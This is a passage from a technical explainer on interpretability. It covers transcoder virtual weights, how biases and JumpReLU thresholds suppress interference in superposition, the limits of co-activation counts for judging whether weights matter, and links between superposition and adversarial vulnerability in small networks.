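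WeightLens is based on the assumption that a raw weight is meaningful only if it is far larger than the others. For each target feature, it first selects candidate tokens whose embeddings align unusually well with the feature's read direction, at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations from the mean, depending on the model. It then finds features in earlier layers whose virtual weights to the target are outliers by at least 3 standard deviations, and adds the tokens that describe those features to the candidates. Finally, it runs each candidate through the model on its own and keeps those that activate the target feature.

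At least some candidates passed this test for 58.8 percent of the features in GPT-2 small, 32.7 percent in Gemma and 25.4 percent in Llama. For Gemma, the researchers compared the weight-based descriptions with ones a language model wrote after seeing texts that activate each feature. They used about 250 features per layer and had another language model help score the descriptions. The weight-based descriptions were about as good or better overall. They were generally clearer and better at predicting texts that activate the feature, but more often left out other things the feature responds to.

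If large weights were mostly accidents, they would be unlikely to lead to working descriptions for so many features. But the percentages count features, and a feature can pass even if most of its large weights are meaningless. The test on single tokens also does much of the filtering, because the outlier threshold alone cannot remove weights that are large by chance. The Gemma transcoders have about 16,000 features per layer, and if their weights followed a bell curve, about 22 weights from each earlier layer would be more than 3 standard deviations above the mean by chance.

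A layer-20 feature in Gemma that responds to the word "all" has large weights from inputs that activate it and from inputs that don't. Two of its strong inputs, features in layers 18 and 16, also appear as inputs in the attribution graph for "The team completed all". On that prompt, the layer-18 feature contributes 8.03 to the layer-20 feature's input, almost as much as the 8.91 from the embedding of "all". But the tokens with the strongest raw weights to the layer-20 feature are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. The layer-18 feature is much easier to interpret because its strongest tokens are variants of "all".

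Other cases were less clear. Among the strongest inputs to a feature for plant-dwelling insects, Golimblevskaia and colleagues found a feature for questions and FAQ pages. Another feature, for Python code that draws charts, has a strong input from a feature for words such as "plots" and "plotted". That connection looks sensible, but the words alone do not activate the chart feature, and the researchers could not tell from the weights whether it is meaningful. The test can therefore reject a real connection that works only in context.

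Success also varied with depth. The method suits the many early-layer features that respond reliably to particular tokens. In Gemma and Llama, the share of features with a working description fell in the middle layers and partly recovered in later ones. Many middle-layer features respond only in specific contexts, and the researchers found the raw weights there particularly noisy. Features without a working weight-based description also tended to have poor activation-based descriptions, so some failures may come from the features rather than from interference.

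Dunefsky and colleagues had earlier read raw weights in a narrower setting. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the answer should be a later year. For each transcoder feature in MLP 10, they ranked the features of MLP 0 by the strength of their fixed connection through one attention head and kept the top ten. They then added up how strongly each two-digit year feeds those ten features, counting stronger connections more. Searching only one source layer and one attention head leaves far fewer candidates, and so far fewer chances for a large accidental weight.

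The transcoders in these studies are also much smaller than the dictionary behind the 18L count. Gemma's transcoders for layers 12 and 21 have about 16,000 features each, of which an average of 6 and 13 are active per token. If features were active independently, an average pair with one feature from each layer would be active together about 44 times in 150 million tokens, compared with 0.012 times for an average pair in the largest 18L dictionary. A search for unused weights in Gemma would find far fewer pairs that are unused only because their features are rare, so a large positive weight with no joint activations would be much better evidence of interference.

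## How biases and thresholds keep the connections silent, and when they fail

A virtual weight affects the model's output only if its source is active and something downstream responds. Even a weight near the top of a ranked list may not affect the output on ordinary text, and the list doesn't show why.

The source feature is usually off, so it contributes nothing. In the largest 18L dictionary, only about one feature in 114,000 is active on a given token.

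Even when the source feature is active, the target may still stay below its threshold. In the first section's invented example, the target has a threshold of 2 and receives 1.5 from the Arabic-script feature, which is not enough to activate it. If the target's other inputs added 0.6 on the same token, the total would be 2.1 and the target would become active.

The model's output has no such threshold. For each possible next token, the model computes a score, called a logit, by taking the inner product of the final residual stream with a fixed vector for that token. It then converts the logits into probabilities. An active source changes every logit whose vector overlaps with its write direction. Some overlap is unavoidable because there are far more tokens than dimensions. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in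 Superposition* that Meta's Llama 3 8B computes more than 128,000 logits from 4,096 dimensions. An accidental contribution to a logit is harmless only when other inputs outweigh it. Suppose the right token's logit is 10 higher than an irrelevant token's. Adding 1 to the irrelevant logit raises that token's probability from about 0.005 percent to 0.012 percent. If the lead were only 0.5, the same contribution would make the irrelevant token the most likely.

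Thresholds also affect the counts in the previous section. A target that stays below its threshold counts as inactive, so the threshold helps produce the lack of co-activation that makes a weight "unused".

### Five features in two dimensions

A small example shows how a bias blocks interference and when it fails. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five equally important features, each active 5 percent of the time, in two dimensions. The five directions formed a regular pentagon, at 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°. Each direction has an overlap of cos 72° = 0.309 with each of its two neighbours and cos 144° = −0.809 with each of the other two.

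If only the feature at 0° is active, with strength 1, its reading is 1. Its two neighbours have readings of 0.309, and the remaining two have readings of −0.809. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zero but leaves the two false responses of 0.309. Adding a bias of −0.309 before the ReLU removes those as well and reduces the active feature's reading to 0.691.

Now suppose that the features at 0° and 144° are both active with strength 1:

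| Feature | From 0° | From 144° | Total | After bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | −0.809 | 0.191 | 0 |
| 72° | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.618 | 0.309 |
| 144° | −0.809 | 1 | 0.191 | 0 |
| 216° | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 288° | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.5 | 0 |

The two features present in the input are off, and the 72° feature between them, which is absent, is on. The bias is large enough to cancel either false contribution to the 72° feature, but not their sum.

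Two neighbouring features can be active together and still be read correctly. If those at 0° and 72° are both active, each raises the other's reading to 1.309, the bias lowers both readings to exactly 1, and the other three features stay off. This works for only the five neighbouring pairs out of the ten possible.

How much this matters depends on how sparse the features are. If they are independent and each is active 5 percent of the time, about one input in 93 has exactly two active features that are not neighbours. The rate falls to about one in 2,000 if each is active 1 percent of the time, and rises to one in ten at 20 percent.

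The example also shows how misleading a count of co-activations can be. For strengths up to 1, the readings at 0° and 144° can both be positive after the bias only if the 72° feature is active too. If each feature is active 5 percent of the time, always with strength 1, the features at 0° and 144° are both active in one input in 400, but both readings are positive in only about one in 8,900.

### ReLU with a bias, and JumpReLU

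Subtracting a constant also weakens the true signals. In the pentagon, the true reading fell from 1 to 0.691, and Shi and colleagues describe this shrinkage in their survey as the general drawback of suppressing interference in such models. A network can compensate by making its directions longer, and Elhage and colleagues found that this is why their trained pentagons did not lie on the unit circle. Directions of length 1.20 with a bias of −0.447 would give a feature of strength 1 a reading of exactly 1. But no single length works for every strength, because the bias subtracts the same amount from weak and strong signals.

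JumpReLU avoids the problem by separating the decision whether a feature is active from the estimate of how active it is. With pre-activation $z$ and threshold $\theta$,

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For one active feature in the pentagon, the three options give:

| True strength | ReLU, bias −0.309 | ReLU, longer directions, bias −0.447 | JumpReLU, threshold 0.309 |
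|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

JumpReLU keeps the full value of every signal above the threshold, but it loses weak signals as the others do. It also doesn't fix the failed pair, because a threshold of 0.309 lets the false reading of 0.618 through unchanged and blocks the true readings of 0.191. A threshold of 0.7 would block the false reading, but it would leave nothing active on that input and would also block any single feature weaker than 0.7.

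Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, used the function in sparse autoencoders. Their training minimised

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \times (\text{number of active features})$$

where $x$ is the model's activation vector, $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction and $\lambda$ is a fixed price per active feature.

Ordinary gradient descent cannot adjust a threshold under this objective. Moving the threshold slightly changes nothing on a given token unless the pre-activation is right at the threshold, so the gradient is zero. But the average loss over many tokens changes smoothly, because a small move always carries a few tokens across. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this change from the tokens whose pre-activations fall in a narrow window around the threshold. Training raises the threshold if features in that window reduce the squared error by less than $\lambda$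 on average, and lowers it if they reduce the error by more.

On activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B, with about 131,000 features per autoencoder, this gave more accurate reconstructions than one leading alternative at every level of sparsity, and was at least as accurate as another. Fewer than 0.06 percent of the features were active on more than a tenth of all tokens. Because these features are active so often, their being off does little to prevent interference from them.

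Training sets the threshold to minimize average loss over the training text, so a combination of features that occurs once in a billion tokens has almost no influence on it. The threshold may therefore fail to block interference from such a rare combination. A JumpReLU transcoder applies the same function to its own pre-activations and has no better guarantee on unusual inputs.

### A hundred active features in 1,024 dimensions

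A language model has many more features active at once than the pentagon. In the earlier example with a million random directions in 1,024 dimensions, suppose that 100 sources are active, each with strength 1. Each contributes an overlap with a typical size of 1/32 to the reading of an unrelated target. The contributions have random signs, so their squares add up, and the total has a standard deviation of

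$$\sqrt{\frac{100}{1{,}024}} \approx 0.31$$

In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) derived the exact distribution of the inactive features' readings for random directions. The readings follow a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation $\|u\|/\sqrt{d}$, where $u$ is the sum of the vectors that the active features have written. A hundred nearly orthogonal unit vectors have a sum of length about 10, which again gives a standard deviation of 0.31.

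With a million features, even rare values of this noise occur on every token. The table shows how many inactive features pass a given threshold by accident, and how often the same noise pushes a true signal below it:

| Threshold | False activations per token | Signals of strength 1 missed | Signals of strength 2 missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55,000 | 5% | almost none |
| 1.0 | 690 | 50% | 0.1% |
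| 1.25 | 32 | 79% | 0.8% |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 95% | 5% |

A threshold of 0.5 would let through 550 false activations for every true one, even though it is more than three times the largest chance overlap between any two features. A threshold of 1.5 leaves about one false activation per token but misses nearly every signal of strength 1. Such signals may well be useful, for example when they carry weak evidence that should count only together with other evidence.

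If all features have the same strength, no threshold in this example keeps both kinds of error rare unless fewer features are active. With 17 active, the noise falls to 0.13, and a threshold of 0.68 gives about 0.07 false activations and 0.11 missed signals per token. A real network can have a wider stream, and its directions need not be random, so language models aren't limited to 17 active features. But the example shows that sparse activity and a threshold alone don't explain how a model could distinguish a hundred active features in 1,024 dimensions.

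The best cutoff depends on what the network computes. Li and colleagues studied a layer that must compute, for every pair of features, whether both are active. Each unit adds up the readings of its two features, so without noise the total is 0, 1 or 2, and the obvious cutoff is 1.5. But when 100 of a million features are active, only 4,950 pairs have both features active, while about 100 million have exactly one. Noise could therefore push far more 1s above the cutoff than 2s below it, so the cutoff should be higher than 1.5.

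When active features are extremely rare, the best cutoff reduces the number of dimensions needed to a quarter. The saving is smaller in the running example, where the formulas imply that making the expected number of errors vanish takes about 29,500 dimensions with a cutoff of 1.5 and 21,500 with the best cutoff. The formulas are exact only in the limit of very large systems, but both figures are more than 20 times the 1,024 dimensions available.

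Li and colleagues also found that errors come in bursts. If one inactive feature has an unusually high reading, the layer's output can wrongly indicate that it is present together with many of the active features at once. The average number of errors can therefore be low even when a few inputs have many errors.

### Computing with imperfect readings

A network may not need to read every feature exactly before using it. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) proved what a network can compute directly from overlapping features when at most $s$ of them are on. They treat each feature as either 0 or 1 and require that reading it along a fixed direction gives the correct value to within some error $\varepsilon$ on every input.

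The main task is again to detect, for every pair of features, when both are on. A single neuron can do this for one pair, because $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is 1 when both features are on and 0 otherwise. But a million features form about 500 billion pairs, far too many for each to have its own neuron.

In this construction, each neuron adds up a random subset of the features, with the same bias of −1. The bias cancels the effect of a single active feature, so a neuron responds only when at least two features in its subset are on, and these are often not the pair being detected. To detect a particular pair, the network averages over all the neurons whose subsets contain both features. All of these neurons respond when both features are on. Otherwise, only a few respond because of other features, and the average stays small.

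For a fixed number of active features $s$, the error is at most of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the width, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the bound takes roughly four times the width. The largest error term in the proof also grows with $s^2$, so doubling the number of active features can quadruple the bound.

Small errors in one layer become noise in the input to the next, and could grow exponentially over many layers. Hänni and colleagues therefore place an error-correcting layer after each computing layer. If the incoming error is small enough, the correcting layer returns the same features with less error. The proof allows roughly $d^{1.5}$ features in $d$ dimensions, so a million features would need about 10,000 dimensions, ignoring logarithmic factors. The guarantee applies only to inputs with few features active at every step, and it covers almost all of them.

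Adler and Shavit (2024) use a different method to reach a similar limit in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. They found that the width needed for certain structured Boolean tasks grows roughly with the square root of the number of outputs. However, their bounds grow exponentially with the number of active features, and they acknowledge that on-or-off features do not fully capture the continuous values in modern models.

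These results show that networks of a given size could filter out interference, but they don't show that training produces such networks. Hänni and colleagues also proved that in a wide enough MLP with random, untrained weights, a researcher can read off whether any given pair of features is on. A researcher can therefore find a quantity in a model's activations that the model never uses.

### The transcoder's thresholds and the model's own neurons

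The thresholds that keep a virtual weight from having an effect belong to the transcoder. The MLP it replaces has no separate unit or threshold for each feature. The MLP receives the same residual stream, with the same accidental overlaps, and its neurons have to do any filtering, perhaps through biases and averaging as in the construction by Hänni and colleagues.

On ordinary text, training makes the transcoder's output approximately match the MLP's. If the MLP does not respond to some interference, a transcoder that reproduces the MLP's output has to keep the corresponding target feature below its threshold. But this does little to explain how the MLP itself avoids responding. The large weight may even exist only in the transcoder, whose read directions are trained separately.

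There is some evidence that language models filter small disturbances. In experiments on GPT-2 small, Heimersheim and Mendel found plateaus around the model's activations, where small changes to an activation vector barely changed the output. Hänni and colleagues cite these experiments as weak evidence for error correction. The result concerns the model as a whole and does not show which component does the filtering.

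A threshold also blocks interference only at its own target. The source's vector remains in the residual stream, where it can still affect attention and the logits. So even if a weight has no effect on any transcoder feature, its source's accidental overlaps can matter elsewhere in the model.

Training does not ensure that the transcoder matches the model on unusual inputs. The transcoder's target feature might activate on interference that the MLP still filters out, or stay off when the MLP responds. A false activation in the transcoder is therefore a reason to test the original model on that input, but it does not prove that the model made the same mistake.

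### Too many active features, or one that is too strong

In the random-direction example, the noise depends only on the length of the stream vector. Raising the number of active features from 100 to 200, each at strength 1, increases the length from 10 to about 14. Amplifying one of the original 100 to strength 10 has the same effect, because that feature then adds as much to the squared length as 100 features at strength 1.

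| Length of the stream vector | Possible cause | False activations at a threshold of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 features of strength 1 | 0.8 |
| 14 | 200 features of strength 1, or one amplified to 10 | 340 |
| 20 | 400 features of strength 1, or one amplified to 17 | 8,200 |

Doubling the number of active features multiplies the false activations by more than 400, because the noise grows while the threshold stays the same. If these activations write their own vectors into the stream, they add to the noise in later layers.

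Researchers often steer a model's behaviour by adding a multiple of a single feature's direction to the residual stream. This also amplifies the contributions of the feature's accidental weights. A weight of 0.15, about the largest that chance produces for one feature, contributes only 0.15 at strength 1. At strength 10 it contributes 1.5, which reaches the threshold without any other input. The targets most likely to switch on by mistake are those at the top of the feature's ranked list, including those it never activates on ordinary text. Side effects of strong steering may therefore come from interference rather than from the concept the feature represents.

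With the rescaling in real transformers, too much activity mainly hides real features instead of creating false ones. If the model shrinks the stream back to length 10 before each read, the noise returns to 0.31, but every true signal shrinks too. With 200 active features, a signal of strength 2 arrives as 1.4, and at a threshold of 1.5 the target misses it 61 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. With 400 active features, the target misses it 95 percent of the time.

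### Inputs that make the interference add up

Random interference stays small because positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, but an attacker can look for an input on which they don't cancel. In the running example, about 1,350 of the million sources have a positive overlap of more than 0.094 with a given target. Sixteen of these, each active with strength 1, are enough to add 1.5 to the target's pre-activation. By comparison, a hundred random sources add that much to only about one target in a million.

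This may help explain adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person would still classify them correctly, but a network makes a mistake. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that a negative bias suppresses interference only while the total stays within bounds, and that an adversary can exceed those bounds by coordinating many small changes. The false activations can then serve as inputs to a further attack at the next layer.

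Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that superposition could make models vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Without superposition, the reading of one feature depends only on the corresponding input, so its row of end-to-end weights is $(1, 0, 0, \dots)$. With superposition, the row is more like $(1, \epsilon, -\epsilon, \epsilon, \dots)$, and an attacker can use every small entry. For an input change of fixed length, the best strategy is to change each input in proportion to its entry, and the effect is then proportional to the length of the row. In the pentagon, the row is $(1,\ 0.309,\ -0.809,\ -0.809,\ 0.309)$, which has length 1.58, so the attack can move a reading 58 percent further than changing only the feature's own input. For a million features in 1,024 dimensions, the average squared length of a row is 977, so the attack can typically move a reading about 31 times as far.

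That figure assumes the attacker can make a tiny change to each of the million inputs and that all of these changes get through. If each source had its own threshold, most of the changes would be too weak to pass. An attacker who can choose only the words of a prompt has even less freedom.

Elhage and colleagues tested the prediction on small networks that reconstruct their inputs. They limited each attack to a tenth of the average input's length and calculated the best attack on each feature from the weights. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition appeared, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They calculated the attacks directly because gradient descent struggled when most ReLUs were off and gave no gradient. For the same reason, a simple search may miss an attack that exists and make a network look safer than it is.

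Gorton and Lewis trained 30 such networks, each with 100 features and 20 dimensions, on data that ranged from dense to sparse. In their main experiments, they added a little noise and then attacked each network with a single gradient step. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, but the networks became noticeably less vulnerable when they stored their features in exactly opposite pairs, even though these features are also in superposition. This may be because an active feature pushes its opposite far below zero, where a small change cannot switch it on. Vulnerability therefore depends on how the overlaps are arranged as well as on the amount of superposition.

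Training networks to resist attacks also reduced superposition. Gorton and Lewis trained new networks on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked inputs, a method called adversarial training, and these networks stored fewer features per dimension. In a comparison of two networks, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one. In an earlier, briefer attempt, Elhage and colleagues eliminated superposition completely only with attacks as large as 80 percent of the input's length.

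Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to explain this effect with the same kind of network. He gave 30 of the 100 features amplitudes of up to 6 and called them robust, and gave the other 70 amplitudes of up to 0.2 and called them non-robust. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four levels of sparsity he tried. Ordinary training dropped none at the two sparsest levels. With fewer features to store, the network needs less superposition.

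The result is clean largely because of the experiment's design. Elimadi limited the attacks to a tenth of the average input's length, but the strong features account for almost all of that length, so the attack was roughly five to seven times as large as the greatest value a weak feature could take. The experiment shows that a network under attack drops features too weak to survive it, but it does not test whether weakness is what makes real features vulnerable. Elimadi also found that adversarial training dropped more features when all features had the same amplitude, though he chose the four sparsity levels from the range where this difference appeared consistently.

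Gorton and Lewis also looked for evidence in a real network, the image classifier ResNet18, using versions that other researchers had trained against attacks of different strengths. Sparse autoencoders with a fixed number of active features reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they have no other explanation. But the measure is indirect, and activations that are simpler for some other reason would also be easier to reconstruct.

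They also counted the active autoencoder features on 100,000 images per condition. In the last of the network's four main stages, an ordinary image activated 126 features on average. A strong attack, which repeatedly adjusted the image to increase the error, raised this to 351, while a weaker, single-step attack raised it only to 128. In the first stage, the strong attack increased the number from 33 to 42. Interference that builds up through the layers would produce this sharp rise in the last stage, but the autoencoder may also reconstruct such unusual activations poorly and use more features as a result.

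Thresholds play no part in the main experiments of Stevinson and colleagues, who studied classifiers whose output is a set of logits. In their simplest task, each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. A linear network passes the input through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes, so the directions for different classes overlap. If $w_j$ is the direction for the correct class and $w_k$ that for the class the attacker wants, the best attack changes the evidence for each class $i$ in proportion to

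$$w_i \cdot (w_k - w_j)$$

The attacker thus changes evidence for classes that seem unrelated to the mistake. The correct answer follows from a simple sum, so the researchers could check that each attack left it unchanged.

Attacks found by gradient search closely matched the direction this formula predicts. Their cosine similarity to it, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions gave 0. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes at right angles, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

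The same geometry affected whether an attack on one network also worked on another. When Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on uncorrelated inputs, the networks arranged their classes differently from run to run, and only 5 percent of attacks transferred. When the inputs followed a strong common pattern of correlation, the networks arranged their classes in nearly the same way, and 98 percent of attacks transferred.

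Researchers trained vision transformers as image classifiers, with a narrow layer just before the logits. They measured how well overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's effect on classes other than the original and the intended one. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of images in ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10. In one example, an attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised it for "ship".

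The narrowest layer also reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 89 to 59 percent, so the strongest correlation comes from a badly impaired classifier. In another experiment, Stevinson and colleagues used no artificial bottleneck and instead increased weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. This reduced the number of dimensions that the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. A common training method can therefore crowd the directions together even when the layer has plenty of room. The researchers stress that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial vulnerability but not necessary for it.

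## Does "never active together" show that a connection is meaningless?

A threshold can stop a large accidental weight from ever having an effect. It is tempting to reason in the other direction as well, and to treat a large weight as accidental whenever its two features never co-activate. Written out, the argument runs:

1. The source and the target never co-activate in a sample of text.
2. So they never co-activate on the inputs the model really receives.
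3. So the source never changes the target's activation.
4. So the weight between them does no work.
5. So the weight is a product of superposition.

Anthropic's researchers earlier suggested that the unused weights in their own models were interference. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, two of them concede that they did so "without further evidence".

### What the sample leaves out

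A count can miss joint activations because they are rare and the sample is too small, as in the 18L count, or because the sample contains the wrong kind of text. 18L has had only pretraining, so pretraining text is a suitable sample. Claude 3.5 Haiku was also trained to act as an assistant, and Ameisen and colleagues trained its CLT on a mixture of pretraining and fine-tuning data. Some of the model's features concern the assistant's own situation, such as whether it has enough information to answer. A count over web pages alone could find no joint activations for two such features even if they were often active together in conversations.

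### When the connection itself keeps the target off

Suppose the two features never activate together, even outside the sample. Whether the source can still affect the target depends on the sign of the weight $w$ between them. When the source has activation $s > 0$, the target's pre-activation $z$ is at or below its threshold $\theta$. Without the source's contribution $sw$, the pre-activation would be $z - sw$.

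If $w$ is positive, the target stays off with or without the connection, as with the unused positive weights in 18L. If $w$ is negative, $z - sw$ is higher than $z$ and may exceed $\theta$. If it does, the two features are never active together because the source keeps the target off through this connection.

Claude 3.5 Haiku contains a circuit of this kind, which Ameisen and colleagues use as a warning. A group of "can't answer" features makes the model more likely to say that it lacks the information. These features are active by default in a conversation, but "known-entity" features, which respond to familiar people and things, suppress them. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the known-entity features suppress the "can't answer" features and the model answers "Basketball". When the user asks about "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name, the "can't answer" features stay active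 and the model apologises. When Anthropic's researchers artificially activated the known-entity features on the Batkin question, the "can't answer" features weakened and the model named a seemingly random sport.

If the known-entity features always completely suppressed the "can't answer" features, the two would never be active together, and every weight between them would look unused in a count of co-activations. Deleting those weights could make the model decline questions it can answer.

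In the real circuit, some of the "can't answer" features were off on the Jordan question, while others were still active but weaker than on the Batkin question. Counting how often features are active together would therefore class some pairs as used and others as unused, even though their connections do the same job. Attribution graph edges also include paths through attention, so part of the suppression may come from an earlier token rather than through the virtual weight on a single token. The circuit is good evidence that inhibition between features matters, but it does not show how many large negative virtual weights are important.

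Ameisen and colleagues expect any filter based on co-occurrence to miss weights through which one feature consistently prevents another from activating. Their method of reordering the "Say a game name" list has this flaw. It multiplies each virtual weight by a measure of joint activation, so a pair that is never active together scores zero even if one feature strongly inhibits the other.

Attribution graphs have a similar limitation, since by default they show only active features. For the "can't answer" circuit, the researchers worked around this by comparing pairs of prompts, one with a known name and one with an unknown name, and keeping the features that were active on at least one of the two. This requires a good guess about which prompts to compare. They also suggest searching for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from being active, meaning that removing a single other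 feature would activate them.

### Whitespace and the newline feature

For *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson measured the weights themselves in a much smaller model. They trained a transformer with one layer and a 256-dimensional residual stream, and fitted a transcoder with 4,096 features to its MLP. Because the model has only one layer, these features receive no input from earlier features. All their input comes from tokens and their positions in the text, directly or through attention.

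Feature 1254 is strongly active only on newline tokens and weakly active on some other whitespace tokens. Its 50 strongest activations all fall within repeated blocks of declarations, such as the member lists common in Java, TypeScript and C#. The feature promotes newlines and other whitespace as the next token.

This is hard to see from a ranked list of the feature's direct weights. The largest positive weights come from positions, as if the feature detected a place in the text. The weight from the newline token is positive but small, far down the list among many other weak positive weights. The strongest negative weights come from whitespace tokens, including some on which the feature is sometimes weakly active.

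The position weights are misleading, because position reaches the feature both directly and through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel. The researchers compared the contributions at every position in 271 stretches of text, of which 151 contained activations of the feature and 120 were a random sample. A straight line fitted to the two contributions had a slope of −0.993 and explained 91 percent of the variation, so their total was nearly constant. The largest total was only about 30 percent of the feature's effective threshold, which combines its bias and its JumpReLU threshold.

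The rest of the input comes from earlier tokens through attention. Newlines and other whitespace both attend to tokens typical of code, such as "public" and ");", and receive similar amounts of input from them. But the other whitespace tokens have negative weights, so the feature needs more input from attention to become active on them. Attention thus indicates that the text is a block of code, and the token weights restrict the feature mostly to newlines.

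For example, suppose the effective threshold is 10 and the two position routes add up to 2 at each position (+6 and −4 at one, +3 and −1 at another). A newline has a weight of +0.5 and a tab has a weight of −4, so the feature needs more than 7.5 from attention on a newline and more than 12 on a tab. If attention supplies 9 from the surrounding code, the total is 11.5 on the newline and 7 on the tab, so the feature is active only on the newline.

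If the attention input never exceeds 12 on a tab, the tab and the feature are never active together. On another whitespace token with a weight of −2, the feature would need only 10 from attention and might occasionally become active. Under a co-activation count, the weaker weight would then be classified as used and the stronger one as unused. Turner and colleagues do not classify individual whitespace tokens this way, but the weights they measured make such a split likely. They also found that the negative whitespace weights and the newline weight were among the feature's most helpful, in that removing them would make the model's predictions worse.

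### Removing the source and checking the threshold

The way to distinguish inhibition from a connection with no effect is to take away the source's contribution and run the target again. With $f$ the target's present activation and $f_{\text{pre}}$ its pre-activation, the change due to the weight is

$$\Delta f = f - \text{JumpReLU}(f_{\text{pre}} - s w)$$

Turner and colleagues use this formula for weights that lead into features. $\Delta f$ is positive when the source raises the target's activation, negative when the source lowers it, and zero when the source has no effect.

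A simpler method, linear attribution, credits the source with $sw$ when the target is active and with zero when the target is off. The credit is zero because the JumpReLU function is flat below its threshold, so a very small change in the pre-activation leaves the output at zero. But removing an inhibitory source can raise the pre-activation enough to cross the threshold.

The invented newline feature shows the difference. To keep the arithmetic simple, its bias is zero and its JumpReLU threshold is 10. Each token is either present or absent, so $s = 1$.

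| Token and setting | Weight | All other input | Total | Total without the weight | $\Delta f$ | Linear attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newline in code | +0.5 | 11 | 11.5, on | 11, on | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tab in code | −4 | 11 | 7, off | 11, on | −11 | 0 |
| Tab in ordinary prose | −4 | 3 | −1, off | 3, off | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated word in prose | +2 | 3 | 5, off | 3, off | 0 | 0 |

In code, removing the tab's weight raises the target feature's activation from 0 to 11, but linear attribution assigns the weight zero. In ordinary prose, removing the weight has no effect because the other inputs are too weak to activate the feature. Measuring the weight's effect therefore requires averaging over many tokens, including those where the target feature is off. The unrelated word has a positive weight, but the feature stays below its threshold, so removal and linear attribution both correctly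 give zero.

The test also takes more computation than counting joint activations, because it needs the target's pre-activation whenever the source is active, even when the target is inactive. On each token, the largest 18L dictionary has about 88 active features, each with several million possible targets in later layers. If active features are spread evenly over the layers, there are about 400 million pairs per token. A researcher could reduce the computation by testing only the largest negative weights, since these are most likely to keep a target below its threshold.

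### What removing one weight misses

Suppose a target has a threshold of 10 and receives 12 from its ordinary inputs, while two inhibitory sources contribute −4 each. The total is 4, so the target is off. Removing either source raises the total to only 8, so the target stays off and $\Delta f$ is zero for both weights. Removing both raises the total to 12 and switches the target on, so two weights can have an important joint effect even when $\Delta f$ is zero for each.

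Such duplication is plausible in the "can't answer" circuit, where several features for known people and answers suppress the same group of targets. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* mentions the nonlinear effects of removing several weights at once as a limitation of its scores. Testing groups of related sources would catch some of these cases, but there are far too many possible groups to test them all.

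A source feature can also affect a target through attention, even if the two are never active on the same token. Ameisen and colleagues traced how 18L completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Attention carries information from features on the word "Digital" to the end of the prompt, where it helps activate features that promote an acronym with D in the right place. Because the source is active on an earlier token than the target, a count of their joint activations on the same token could easily be zero. Removing the same-token virtual weight would then change nothing, but the source would still affect the target through attention.

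Even if a weight has no effect on any real input, a researcher cannot delete it alone from the original model. The write and read directions that produce it are also part of many other connections. As Turner and colleagues point out, removing one virtual weight does not correspond to any edit of the model's own parameters. The lack of effect therefore applies only to one entry in the global graph, and the directions that produce it may still be indispensable.

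A nonzero $\Delta f$ also doesn't prove that a weight is useful, because the change may make the prediction worse. Whether it does depends on the model's loss. Olah and colleagues discuss more than one definition of interference.

### Features that share a meaning

Even if a weight passes every test so far and truly has no effect, something other than superposition may explain its size.

One possible cause is feature splitting, the tendency of large dictionaries to learn narrower features. In the acronym example, three separate features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter, D, matters for the acronym, and all three features feed the same set of later features. Ameisen and colleagues group such features by hand into "supernodes".

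Splitting can produce large unused weights even if the model has room for every concept. Take three orthogonal unit vectors: $g$ for the general meaning of a word, $c_1$ for legal texts and $c_2$ for sports reports. A dictionary splits the concept into a legal and a sports version at two different layers, and each version uses the same direction for reading and writing:

$$v_1 = 0.8\,g + 0.6\,c_1, \qquad v_2 = 0.8\,g + 0.6\,c_2$$

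The virtual weight from the earlier legal feature to the later legal feature is $0.64 + 0.36 = 1$. The weight from the earlier legal feature to the later sports feature is 0.64, because the two share only the general part. If the earlier features have an activation of 1 and the later features have a threshold of 0.8, the earlier legal feature activates the later legal feature but not the later sports feature. The legal and sports features are never active together if no text belongs to both contexts.

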